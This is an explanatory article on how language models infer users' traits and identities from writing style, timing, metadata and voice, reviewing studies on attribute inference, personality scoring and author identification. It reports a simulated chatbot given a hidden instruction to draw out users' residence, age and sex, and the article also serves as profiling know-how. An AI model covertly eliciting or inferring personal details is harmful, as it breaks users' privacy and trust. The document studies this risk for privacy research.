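# What language models can infer about their users from writing style, timing, metadata and voice

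## What are incidental signals, and who can read them?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people converse with such a model. People ask them about work, health, money and family, and with each question they also reveal, without particularly meaning to, things like how they spell, when they are awake, which network they use and how their voice sounds. An *incidental signal* is evidence about a person that they give off while doing something else, as opposed to what they state about themselves.

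Take an ordinary message, typed on a phone at twenty to seven on a Tuesday morning:

> hi, the neighbours have put a skip out front again and my mum cant get her chair past it, who do i ring at the council

The writer mentions only neighbours, a mother and a blocked path. Anything else has to be inferred from incidental signals. Most Americans would write "neighbors" and call the skip a dumpster, so Britain is likely, though Ireland and Australia are possible. The missing apostrophe and lowercase "i" could come from haste or lifelong habit. The topic suggests that the mother probably uses a wheelchair and that the writer probably lives with her or nearby. Someone dealing with this before seven in the morning may well be her carer.

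Other signals lie outside the text. They include the time the message was sent, the make of phone, and the IP address, which identifies an internet connection and usually places it in a rough area. They also include the timing of each key press and release, with pauses and corrections, which researchers call *keystroke dynamics*. If the writer had spoken the message instead, the recording would also have captured their accent, their pitch and any background noise.

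A sentence can state one fact and incidentally signal another. "My mum cant get her chair past it" states something about the mother and also gives clues about the writer. A workable test is whether the sentence asserts the fact in question. "I'm a carer in Leeds" asserts the writer's role and location, while the sentence about the chair asserts neither. The test matters because a model that seems to have inferred a fact has often just read it in the text. *Truesight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is named after an informal term for a model's ability to tell things about an author that the text does not contain. The post lists ordinary explanations that a tester must rule out before crediting a model with reading style. The text may contain the answer outright ("As a German engineer"), a company or place name may give it away, the formatting may be distinctive, or the model may have encountered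 that author's writing in training.

### Traits, names and links

*Attribute inference* means estimating a trait such as age, sex, location or income from indirect evidence. "British, probably a carer" is an attribute inference. *Author identification* means naming the person or account that wrote a text. *Account linking* means deciding that two accounts or records belong to the same person, even if nobody learns that person's name. For example, an observer might match the message above to a forum account that has been complaining about the same skip. If a surname appears in that account's older posts, the observer has also identified the writer. Author identification and account linking often use *stylometry*, the study of measurable writing habits, to tell authors apart.

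European regulators have arrived at a similar division. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, sets three criteria in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Data pass if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to records elsewhere, or infer something specific and meaningful about that person. (Isolating a record is weaker than naming its author: a record can be unique without anyone knowing whose it is.)

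The word "meaningful" excludes guesses that can seem insightful but use no information about the person. In the EDPB's example, someone reads that green is a popular colour and infers that Connor likes green. As one check, the EDPB proposes removing the person's own records from the original data and seeing whether the same inference can still be made. For the same reason, guessing that the writer of the skip message is an adult would not count as a meaningful inference from the message if most of the chatbot's users are adults.

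### Five observers

An *observer* is any person, company or program that draws an inference about the user. The model that answers the message and the company running the chatbot are both observers, but the company receives more than the words. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists the IP address, the time of the request, device and browser details, account information and any audio the user provides. A company can also run other programs, including other models, over its logs long after the chat has ended.

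A third-party tracker is an advertising or analytics firm whose code the chatbot's operator has placed on the page. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) reports that this code can collect the page's address, a page title that may repeat words from the prompt, identifiers for the chat or the user, and sometimes the conversation itself, when the code records the page for later replay.

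Someone watching the network might be an internet provider, a state agency with access to the provider's lines, or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi. Encryption hides the words from all of them, but they can still see when traffic flows, which IP addresses it flows between, and often the server's name. The IETF's *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, an internet standard, hides that name when a connection opens, though unencrypted address look-ups can still reveal it. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a method for guessing the topic of a chat from the sizes and timing of its encrypted packets.

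The last observer is a person who pastes someone else's text into a model, such as a manager with an anonymous complaint or a stalker with a forum post. The writer may never have used a chatbot, and no chatbot setting will protect them.

The table gives the normal case for each. Products and settings vary.

| Signal | The model | The company | A third-party tracker | Someone watching the network | A person who pastes the text |
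|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and spelling | Yes | Yes | Only if its code copies the page text | No | Yes |
| Topic | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, from the page title or text | At most a hint | Yes |
| Hour of use | Only if the company adds it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the text has a timestamp |
| IP address and rough location | Only if the company adds them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Device and browser | Only if the company adds them | Yes | Yes | Little | No |
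| Account name and email | Only if the company adds them | Yes | Sometimes | No, though an internet provider knows its own customer | At most a public username |
| Typing rhythm | No | Only if its code times the keys | Only if its code times the keys | Normally no | No |
| Sound of the voice | Only if the model takes in sound directly | Yes, if the user speaks | Normally no | No | Only with a recording |

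A tracker that holds an email address and a company that holds the chats could together identify someone neither could identify alone. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) therefore assesses anonymity from each party's "perspective", which includes whatever that party could reasonably obtain from others, so the same record can be anonymous for one holder and personal data for another.

### What reaches the model

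The model's column has many conditions, and it is the one people most often get wrong. A text model receives only its *context window*, which Anthropic's *Context windows* page defines as all the text the model can reference when it generates a response. This is separate from the much larger body of text the company trained it on. For each reply, the chatbot's software assembles a new context window from the user's message, the chat so far and a system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions. The software may also add *memory*, the notes or summaries that some chatbots carry over from earlier chats. The company's servers may hold the user's IP address, phone model and three years of log-ins, but the model receives only what the software writes into the context window.

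How much the software writes in depends on the company. Duck.ai is a chat service that forwards questions to other firms' models. Its operator, DuckDuckGo, receives the user's IP address, as any website does, and strips it out before passing the request on. What the model's host gets is the date, the time zone and the preferred system of units, plus a city if the user has switched that option on. (Even this is something. For the skip message, the time zone alone would go a long way towards settling Britain against Australia.)

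ChatGPT in the spring of 2025 was close to the opposite case. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, got the chatbot to print the summary that OpenAI's software had been adding to new chats. It included Willison's country, device, local hour, account name, account age in weeks and average message length. The model got these details from the software rather than deducing them from his prose.

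Published documents only partly show which incidental signals reach a model. The system prompt in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) has a slot for the current date and time, but contains nothing about the user's location, device or IP address. However, Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt for each current model, and according to its *System prompts* page, chats with web search turned on use others. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot may use an approximate location, taken from the IP address, to give local results.

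All this makes anecdotes hard to interpret. Willison once asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume, and the picture came back with a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where Willison lives. The town had come up in earlier chats, and ChatGPT's memory feature had carried it over. The same feature spoiled a test of whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, and Willison had to start the test again. When a chatbot names a user's town, the reply looks the same whether the user mentioned the town months ago, the company supplied it, or the model inferred it from the user's wording.

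### Inference as a change in odds

A clue such as the spelling of "neighbours" proves nothing by itself. It shifts the odds, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the odds before seeing the clue, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the clue if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

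Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of a chatbot's English-language users live in Britain, and that 90% of them spell "neighbours" with a *u*, compared with 10% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 9 gives odds of 1 to 1, so the spelling raises the probability that the user lives in Britain from 10% to 50%. The "hi" at the start of the message has a likelihood ratio near 1, because people everywhere write it about equally often, so it barely changes the probability.

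Strong clues can still leave a claim very improbable. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a condition that affects one person in 15,000 and an eye feature found in 70% of people who have the condition and 7% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is 10, which is fairly strong evidence, yet someone with the feature still has only about one chance in 1,500 of having the condition. Rare traits are hard to infer for this reason, and an observer who ignores this rarity will wrongly attribute them to many people.

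Each further clue multiplies the odds again, but only by what it adds to the earlier ones. Suppose "mum" also had a likelihood ratio of 9 on its own. If the two clues were independent, the odds would rise from even to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. They aren't independent, since Australians who write "neighbours" mostly write "mum" as well. Among people who use the *u*, "mum" might be only twice as common in Britain as elsewhere, which would make the odds 2 to 1, or 67%.

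Forensic scientists use the same rule to weigh any two rival explanations, A and B, as the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* explains. How much the evidence favors A depends heavily on the choice of B. A spelling that distinguishes a British writer from an American one does almost nothing to distinguish that writer from an Irish one. The rule determines how confident anyone should be given the evidence. A language model doesn't have to carry out the multiplication, and it can be less or more confident than the rule justifies.

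### Identity in bits

Naming a person means starting from much longer odds, and it is easier to count the evidence in *bits*. One bit halves the number of candidates. Since 2 multiplied by itself 33 times is about 8.6 billion, roughly 33 bits single out one person among eight billion. A primer from the EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gives the formula for what each fact contributes:

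bits = −log₂(share of people for whom the fact is true)

Learning someone's sex gives about 1 bit of identifying information, and learning their birthday, without the year, gives 8.51. Rare answers give more than common ones. On the 2007 figures that the EFF uses, living in the Beverly Hills postal district 90210, with its 21,733 residents, gives 18.21 bits, and living in 40203, a part of Louisville with 452 residents, gives 23.81. The number of bits needed to identify someone also depends on how many people it could be. A manager who knows that one of 1,000 employees wrote a complaint needs only about 10 bits to identify the writer.

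Bits of information from separate facts can be added together only when the facts are independent. Learning that someone is a Capricorn gives 3.58 bits by itself, but none if you already know their birthday. If you know only that the birthday is in December, it gives 1.63 bits, because 10 of December's 31 days fall under Capricorn. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook adds the bits for US postal code, sex and full birth date and gets 29.7. In theory, that is enough to single out anyone in the US, which has between 2²⁸ and 2²⁹ people, but Cook warns that the sum treats the facts as independent when they overlap somewhat. For example, women live longer, so a person's age gives some information about their sex.

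Incidental signals also yield guesses, whereas the formula assumes known facts. Knowing a writer's sex provides 1 bit of information, but a guess that is right 80% of the time for each sex provides only about 0.28 bits on average. Averages also hide the people most at risk, since a signal that reveals almost nothing about most users can still expose the one person in the pool with a very unusual habit. A note on the website Low Entropy argues that entropy, the average number of bits, is a poor basis for privacy analysis, as is any other single statistic.

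### How researchers score the guesses

A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. The *majority baseline* is the score obtained by always giving the most common answer. If 90% of users are adults, a program that always answers "adult" is right 90% of the time without using any information about individual users.

Methods for identifying authors and linking accounts may give no answer in some cases, so researchers report two figures. *Precision* is the share of guesses that are right. *Recall* is the share of targets that the method correctly finds. If a method is tested on 200 anonymous authors, names 50 of them and gets 45 right, its precision is 90% and its recall is 22.5%. Precision matters to someone who fears a false accusation, and both figures matter to someone who hopes to stay hidden.

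The *F1 score* combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. It is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low. The method just described scores 0.36.

Tests of typing and voice more often use the *equal error rate*. A biometric system has a threshold for how close a match must be. A looser threshold accepts more impostors, and a stricter one rejects more genuine users. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally frequent. At a rate of 5%, the system accepts one impostor in twenty and rejects one genuine user in twenty.

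## What can a model tell about a person from their writing?

Everyone who can read a chat sees its wording, and a few lines of ordinary text can carry several kinds of clue. Take another invented message:

> I live here since September and must hand in my dissertation until 14 August, but my flatmate moves out the same week and the landlord wants to keep our deposit. Can you write him an email, polite but firm? Keep it short, I'm about to get the tram at the Foot of the Walk.

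The writer doesn't name a city, an age or a home country, but a model can infer the city from the tram stop. The Foot of the Walk is a junction in Leith, in the north of Edinburgh, and people elsewhere have little reason to mention it. Mentioning it alongside "I live here" makes it close to certain that the writer lives in Edinburgh.

On its own, "flatmate" would suggest Britain, Ireland, Australia or New Zealand, since an American would probably say "roommate". But the word adds little once the tram stop has placed the writer in Edinburgh, just as "mum" added little to "neighbours" in the earlier example.

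A writer's topic and details about their stage of life can help a model estimate their age. Someone who arrived in September and has a dissertation due in mid-August is very likely on a one-year British master's course, and most students on those courses are in their twenties. This is weaker evidence than the tram stop, because some people take a master's degree at fifty.

Two small errors are clues to the writer's first language. The writer uses the present tense where a native English speaker would write "I've lived here since September", and "until" where a native speaker would write "by 14 August". German uses the present tense for a stay that is still going on, and the German word *bis* means both "until" and "by". But Polish shares both features, so the errors don't show whether the writer is German or Polish. To guess between the two, an observer would have to rely on how many students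 of each nationality live in Edinburgh.

The message contains almost no information about the writer's sex, so a careful observer would give only the base rate. But most experiments make the model choose, and stereotypes can influence that choice most when there is no evidence.

Only "flatmate" and the two errors are strictly matters of style. The other clues come from what the person is writing about. The main experiments give the model both kinds of clue together, so their scores reflect content as well as style.

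### What GPT-4 got from Reddit

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to language models' ability to infer personal details from writing. In one example, a commenter complains about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn", a right turn made from the left-hand lane. GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns at some intersections.

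For the main test, the researchers took 520 public profiles from the discussion site Reddit, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the profiles themselves and wrote down what they could tell about eight traits. They also rated how certain they were and how hard each trait had been to work out. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" about and asked nine models to infer the same traits from the comments.

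GPT-4's first guess matched the human labelers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (98%), place of birth (93%) and relationship status (92%), followed by location (86%), age (78%), occupation (72%), education (68%) and income (63%). The labelers spent about 112 hours labeling the comments. The researchers estimated that the model needed 1/240 of that time, or roughly half an hour, and a hundredth of the money. Unlike the model, the labelers could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for harder cases.

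The answer key consists of human guesses and covers only traits for which a human reader could find an answer. So 85% is how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader who had found an answer. The model's chance of getting a given trait right for a random Reddit user must be lower if many users reveal nothing about that trait. The researchers had also picked forums where people tend to reveal personal details.

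Many of the labels were also easy to infer. Of the 1,184 that the researchers first recorded, 872 fell into the two easiest of five grades, and some comments simply stated the trait. When the researchers ran the comments through commercial software that blanks out places, names, dates, ages and similar giveaways, GPT-4's accuracy on location dropped from 86% to 55%. Much of the original score therefore came from explicit mentions, but GPT-4 could still locate more than half of the writers from the text that the software left.

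In a further test, the researchers simulated a chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out its users' place of residence, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, and in the user role it was told not to reveal these details. The chatbot's first guess was right 59% of the time. No real people took part, so the figure depends on how well GPT-4 imitates a person trying to keep this information private.

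Because the Reddit profiles belonged to real people, the team didn't publish them, and other researchers couldn't repeat the test. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) built a substitute, SynthPAI, in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. They created profiles of 300 fictional people with GPT-4's help and had language models play them in 103 discussion threads. The resulting dataset has 7,823 comments and 1,110 human-checked trait labels. Volunteers could barely tell these comments from real ones, and tests of 18 models led to the same conclusions as the Reddit data.

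SynthPAI let researchers compare models and defenses on shared data. It's less useful for estimating how exposed an ordinary person is, because its comments came from models instructed to strongly reflect a character's traits without stating them, and real people don't plant such clues. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, compared real chats with three other synthetic collections and found the real ones harder to interpret. When a model listed facts about the users, human annotators judged an additional 22% of the facts from real chats to be problematic.

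In the Reddit test, Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 66% with 70 billion. The link between size and skill is less clear in newer models. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) compared several privacy attacks and found that larger models reveal more memorized training data, whereas attribute inference varies with the model and how its makers trained it.

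### A thousand ChatGPT histories

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) provides the best evidence on real chatbot use. It analyzes the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people (456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan). The donors came from Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. To check inferences about them, the study used the age and country they gave in a survey and the gender listed in Clickworker's records.

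The researchers first tried to remove whatever the donors had stated about themselves. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B label every message, then dropped those in which the writer self-identified by age, gender, family role, religion or background. They instructed the model to mark messages like "I am a single mom of two" for removal, but not ones like "How do I pay my loan?" The same model then guessed each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. It made each guess twenty times, first from the earliest 5% of the history, then from the earliest 10%, and so on up to the whole.

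This filter targets self-identification, so it might miss a question about the writer's own pregnancy, which comes very close to stating a sex. The paper is also inconsistent about whether place names were removed. Its introduction describes software that removed named entities, which include places, but its methods section describes using that software only for a separate count of disclosures. If words like "Lagos" and "Karachi" stayed in, part of the country score comes from reading place names, which takes little inference.

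The F1 scores in the table are averages of each group's score, weighted by group size. The trained classifier is a conventional program that learned from word counts, style measures and topics in the chats of donors whose traits it was given.

| Trait | Llama 3.3, F1 | Majority baseline, F1 | Trained classifier, F1 | Llama 3.3, share right from first 5% | Llama 3.3, share right from full history |
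|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 59% | 81% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 73% | 76% |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 43% | 52% |

The majority baseline does worse on weighted F1 than on accuracy. Always answering "male" is right for 697 of the 1,057 donors (66%), but its weighted F1 is only 0.52 because it scores zero on women. The model's accuracy is 76%, so it does beat the baseline, but by much less than the F1 scores seem to show. On age, the model's accuracy is 52% against the baseline's 40%, and its F1 is barely above the trained classifier's.

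The model was impressive at guessing a person's country. It was right 81% of the time, even though it could name any country in the world, while always answering "India" would have been right 43% of the time. Language helped with the Brazilians, many of whom wrote in Portuguese.

The model's accuracy on gender hardly rose after the first 5% of messages, although its accuracy on country kept climbing. The donated collection held 1.24 million messages, so the average donor had written about a thousand, and 5% of that is about fifty. Zaman and Garimella also measured how much history the model needed before its guess was right and stayed right. The median was 5%, the smallest share they tested, for gender and country, and 70% for age. These medians exclude people for whom the model never settled on the right answer.

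Before filtering, 34.5% of those messages contained personal information, and half the donors had revealed something within the first 14% of their history. Few of these disclosures were statements like "I am 25". A quarter concerned work or education, 19% habits and lifestyle, and 12% mood or state of mind, while only 1.5% concerned age and 0.3% gender, so a filter aimed at demographic statements leaves nearly all the other disclosures in place.

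The researchers tried four open models on 100 samples for each trait. Llama 3.3 got the country right 83% of the time, while the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got it right 68% of the time. Llama 3.3 dates from late 2024, and the researchers ran it in a compressed form. A current leading model would probably score higher, though it could also refuse to answer.

A group of 212 Indian donors also handed over their Google and YouTube histories. The same model guessed six traits from each source, with these weighted F1 scores:

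| Trait | ChatGPT chats | YouTube searches | Google searches | YouTube videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Chats are better than searches for inferring age, education and voting, which people tend to reveal while explaining a situation, but searches are better for religion and income. Religion is easy to infer from YouTube searches because people type in the names of prayers and rituals, while the videos they watch are a noisier mixture. The small differences in the gender row mean little, because only 38 of the 212 people were women. A chat history seems to be about as revealing as the search histories that advertisers have used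 for two decades, though it reveals somewhat different things.

### Guessing from a single conversation

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) report a result that looks quite different. They used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 English conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries who had described themselves in a survey. Kimi K2.6, a much newer open model than Llama 3.3, read one conversation at a time and picked an answer for each of seven traits. It refused about 500 conversations, mostly on controversial subjects. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which the researchers averaged so that they equal the percentage of right answers.

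| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the majority baseline on only two of seven traits, and it did no better than random guessing on education. It gave common answers such as "male" and "native speaker" too often.

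A model can encode a fact about the user that doesn't show up in its answer. To check for this, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that look for a given fact in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). They probed two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. In some of the later layers, the probes beat the baselines on almost every trait, but the signal was weak. When the choice was between two equally common groups, the best probes reached F1 scores of around 70, where chance is about 50. These models therefore encode a little about the user from one conversation, most clearly how well the user writes English.

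Some of the disagreement with Zaman and Garimella disappears when both results are measured as gains over the majority baseline. On gender, Kimi gained nine percentage points, and Llama 3.3 gained ten with access to entire histories. One team reported its result as an F1 of 0.76, and the other included its result in a mostly negative finding.

The results for age do differ. Llama 3.3 beat its baseline by twelve points, while Kimi fell two points short. The most likely reason is the amount of text, because Llama 3.3 needed a lot of history before its guesses about age settled.

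The task differed as well. In about 60% of the PRISM conversations, the organizers told participants to discuss their values or something controversial. People given those instructions have less reason to paste in a cover letter or ask about a local bus, which is how everyday chats reveal so much. The seven traits Kimi had to infer also didn't include country, the one Llama 3.3 inferred best. Neplenbroek and colleagues switched off Kimi's step-by-step reasoning to reduce computing costs, whereas Zaman and Garimella had their model write a short explanation before each answer, which made it more accurate.

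The Reddit test is at the other extreme. Models could read whole profiles, and the answer key included only traits that a human had managed to find. This difference in tests explains how GPT-4 could be right about sex 98% of the time in 2023 and Kimi 59% of the time in 2026 without models having got worse.

How much can be inferred about a user depends on the observer. A model with no memory of earlier chats has only one conversation to go on and often can't do better than guess the most common answer, while the company has the user's whole history. The topic of a single conversation is plain, however, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topics serve to some extent as proxies for demographic groups and predict the advice models give better than the groups themselves do.

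### Who is exposed and who is misread

Zaman and Garimella's averages hide large differences between groups. Llama 3.3 correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It misidentified 46% of the women as men (165 of 360) and 8% of the men as women (56 of 697). It identified the right country for 95% of the Indians, 81% of the Brazilians, 75% of the Nigerians and 53% of the Pakistanis. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

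To find out why, the researchers went through 600 of the model's explanations. Four assumptions kept coming up:

- Technical subjects such as Linux, programming and finance point to a man.
- Advanced technical skill points to someone in the West.
- Fluent English without local slang or currency points to an American.
- Modern software and current interests point to someone young.

A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the errors are consistent with these assumptions. When the model named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or Britain 113 times out of 124. It also placed older donors who discussed things like 3D-modeling software in younger age brackets.

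The Western assumption doesn't account for every mistake about country. The model's precision for India was 0.88, so it also placed about 60 Brazilians, Nigerians and Pakistanis there. More text sometimes made the model less accurate. It placed 94% of the Brazilians correctly with a quarter of the history, but only 81% with all of it. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but it may be because some Brazilians wrote more in English later on.

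Some of these mistakes surely come from prejudice in the training data, but an observer with perfectly accurate statistics would still make many of them if it had to give a single best guess. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of male users and 30% of female users ask chatbots about code, a likelihood ratio of 2. The donors included about two men for every woman, so a coding question raises the odds that a user is male from 2:1 to 4:1. "Male" is then the best guess for anyone who asks about code, and it's right 80% of the time but wrong for every woman who asks. The observer could avoid this by giving a probability instead of a guess, but Zaman and Garimella's prompt, like many practical uses, allowed only "male" or "female".

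People who fit the pattern are therefore the most exposed. A male software developer may reveal his gender within the first few dozen messages, and after that, filtering out his self-descriptions no longer hides it. A woman in the same job may keep hers hidden, but only because the model wrongly profiles her as a man. If that profile determines which job or loan advertisements she sees, the error harms her while giving her little privacy. Wrong guesses about age also do harm when a company uses them to decide who is an adult.

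In chats, models can also mistake the details of a task for facts about the user, because people use chatbots to produce text about someone else. This is mostly not a problem with forum posts. Zhang and colleagues categorized why annotators had doubted 1,225 of the facts that a model had listed about users. In 54% of cases the model had overgeneralized, for example by concluding from one request for a translation that the user was learning French. In 20% the visible text didn't support the claim at all. In 16% the model had confused the task with the person, for example by recording that a user had five years of marketing experience when the user had asked for a cover letter for a fictional applicant.

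Many such errors are easy to fix. The researchers trained a small classifier on the human judgments to flag doubtful facts, then had the original model revise them. In a trial with 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. The annotators agreed with one another only modestly, so both figures are imprecise, but checking and revising the model's guesses evidently made far fewer of them false.

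### Personality

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, whose opposite is emotional stability. Each trait is a scale, so researchers usually report the correlation, *r*, between the model's scores and those from the person's own questionnaire. An *r* of 0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means they line up perfectly. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a model with an *r* of 0.2 places about 56% of people on the correct side of the average, compared with 50% by chance. This rises to 63% at 0.4 and 75% at 0.7.

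Some of the strongest results come from people talking freely about themselves. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models transcripts of spontaneous thoughts and daily video diaries. Without special training for the task, the models produced scores that agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as ratings by others typically do, or better. Averaging the seven models' scores worked best. *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan news release about the study, suggests that AI may understand people better than their family and friends do. The release later notes that the study didn't test the models against family and friends; the comparison relies on agreement rates from earlier research. The study also had only a little over 160 participants.

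Similar methods work for symptoms of mental illness. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports an average correlation of 0.42 between people's ratings of their own symptoms and models' ratings based on a few minutes of their recorded speech. Ratings by close friends, relatives and clinicians typically correlate with people's own at 0.43 to 0.45.

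Results from interviews were much less consistent. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, used transcripts from 518 people. When they simply asked GPT-5 mini for scores, the best correlation on any trait was 0.16, and several were slightly negative. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini (trained it further on transcripts with known scores). In the better of two runs, its correlations reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but it still failed on openness.

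The 0.72 may not be reliable. The researchers tested the model on a single held-out fifth of the sample, about a hundred people. The participants came from five older studies of different groups, including firefighters, multiple sclerosis patients and first-year students. If those groups differ in average personality, a model could score well by recognizing which group a person belongs to. For comparison, *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes an earlier system for job interviews that had over three million transcripts and averaged 0.37.

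How well a chatbot can infer a user's personality from conversation depends a lot on its instructions. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had people talk to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. The average correlation between inferred and measured personality traits was 0.44 when the chatbot was instructed to draw out information relevant to personality, and 0.22 when the instructions put more weight on natural conversation.

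Only one of these studies used people's own past chats. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people in the United States and Britain. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three levels on each personality trait, and it did better than chance in several cases but not all. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports a top accuracy of 61%. According to Desmarais, the model did well on agreeableness and emotional stability, did poorly on conscientiousness, and improved with longer histories.

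The model's accuracy also depended on the subject of the chats. In conversations about relationships and personal reflection, its accuracy on extraversion was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline were one in three, for example, the model would be right 48% of the time. Someone relying on a model that accurate would misjudge about half of users, but could still benefit from using it on millions of people, for instance by matching the tone of an advertisement or a political message to each person's likely temperament.

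## Can a model name the author of a single text?

Even an accurate list of traits usually fits thousands of people, but identifying an author means narrowing them to one. Traditional stylometry does this by comparing the unsigned text with samples of each candidate's writing. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the frequency of common words to decide whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written the disputed essays in *The Federalist*. They had two candidates and plenty of signed writing by each. A language model that reads one unsigned text has no such samples in its context window, so it could recognize the author only from what it learned in training.

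In the spring of 2026 several people reported that a single text was enough for a model to name its author. The journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished draft into Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, and asked who wrote them. The draft was the start of a column about the Ukrainian television comedy *Servant of the People*. Claude named Piper, while ChatGPT guessed the commentator Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

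Piper describes the test in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. Claude could have got her name from her account, so she had memory off and used incognito mode. She then asked a friend to run the test on his computer, and ran it again through the API, which programmers use to send text to a model without the chatbot's software around it. Claude named her each time. When one reader tried to repeat the test, the reader's account settings skewed the result. Claude kept naming writers from a list in those settings until the reader deleted it, and then repeatedly answered "Kelsey Piper".

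Claude also recognized Piper in a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from fifteen years earlier. The essay describes her competitive debating, which is a clue to her identity apart from her style. Claude failed to identify friends of hers who had published little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a Discord channel, it guessed two other members of the channel, one of them Piper. She thinks friends pick up each other's verbal habits. A reader suggested that Claude might have learned in training that Piper likes to play this guessing game, which would make her a good guess whenever someone asks it to name an author.

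### The same question thirty times

Piper's article mostly gives one answer per text. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), Olli Järviniemi repeated the question 30 times. Järviniemi is a Finnish mathematician who has also published research on deception by language models. He gave Claude two short messages he had sent to friends, translated from Finnish, and said he was testing whether models could identify him. Claude answered "Olli Järviniemi" 12 times, "Oliver Järviniemi" once and "Kaj Sotala" 17 times. Sotala is another Finn who writes on LessWrong. Someone who ran the test only once, without knowing the answer, would more likely have got the wrong name.

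The messages contained strong clues. In one, the author mentioned listing about twenty Finns and asking Claude which of them had written a certain text. There can't be many Finns who test language models for author recognition. When Järviniemi gave Claude only the other message, in the original Finnish, Claude named Sotala in 23 of 30 trials and Järviniemi (or "Oliver Järviniemi") in four.

Rauno Arike, an Estonian researcher, tried something similar and found that a single fact could change the answer. Two of his three pairs of messages mostly produced the name of another Estonian, Kaarel Hänni. The third pair mentioned MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and produced Arike's name seven times out of ten. When he changed that pair to refer to Finland instead of Estonia, the guesses split evenly between Arike and Järviniemi.

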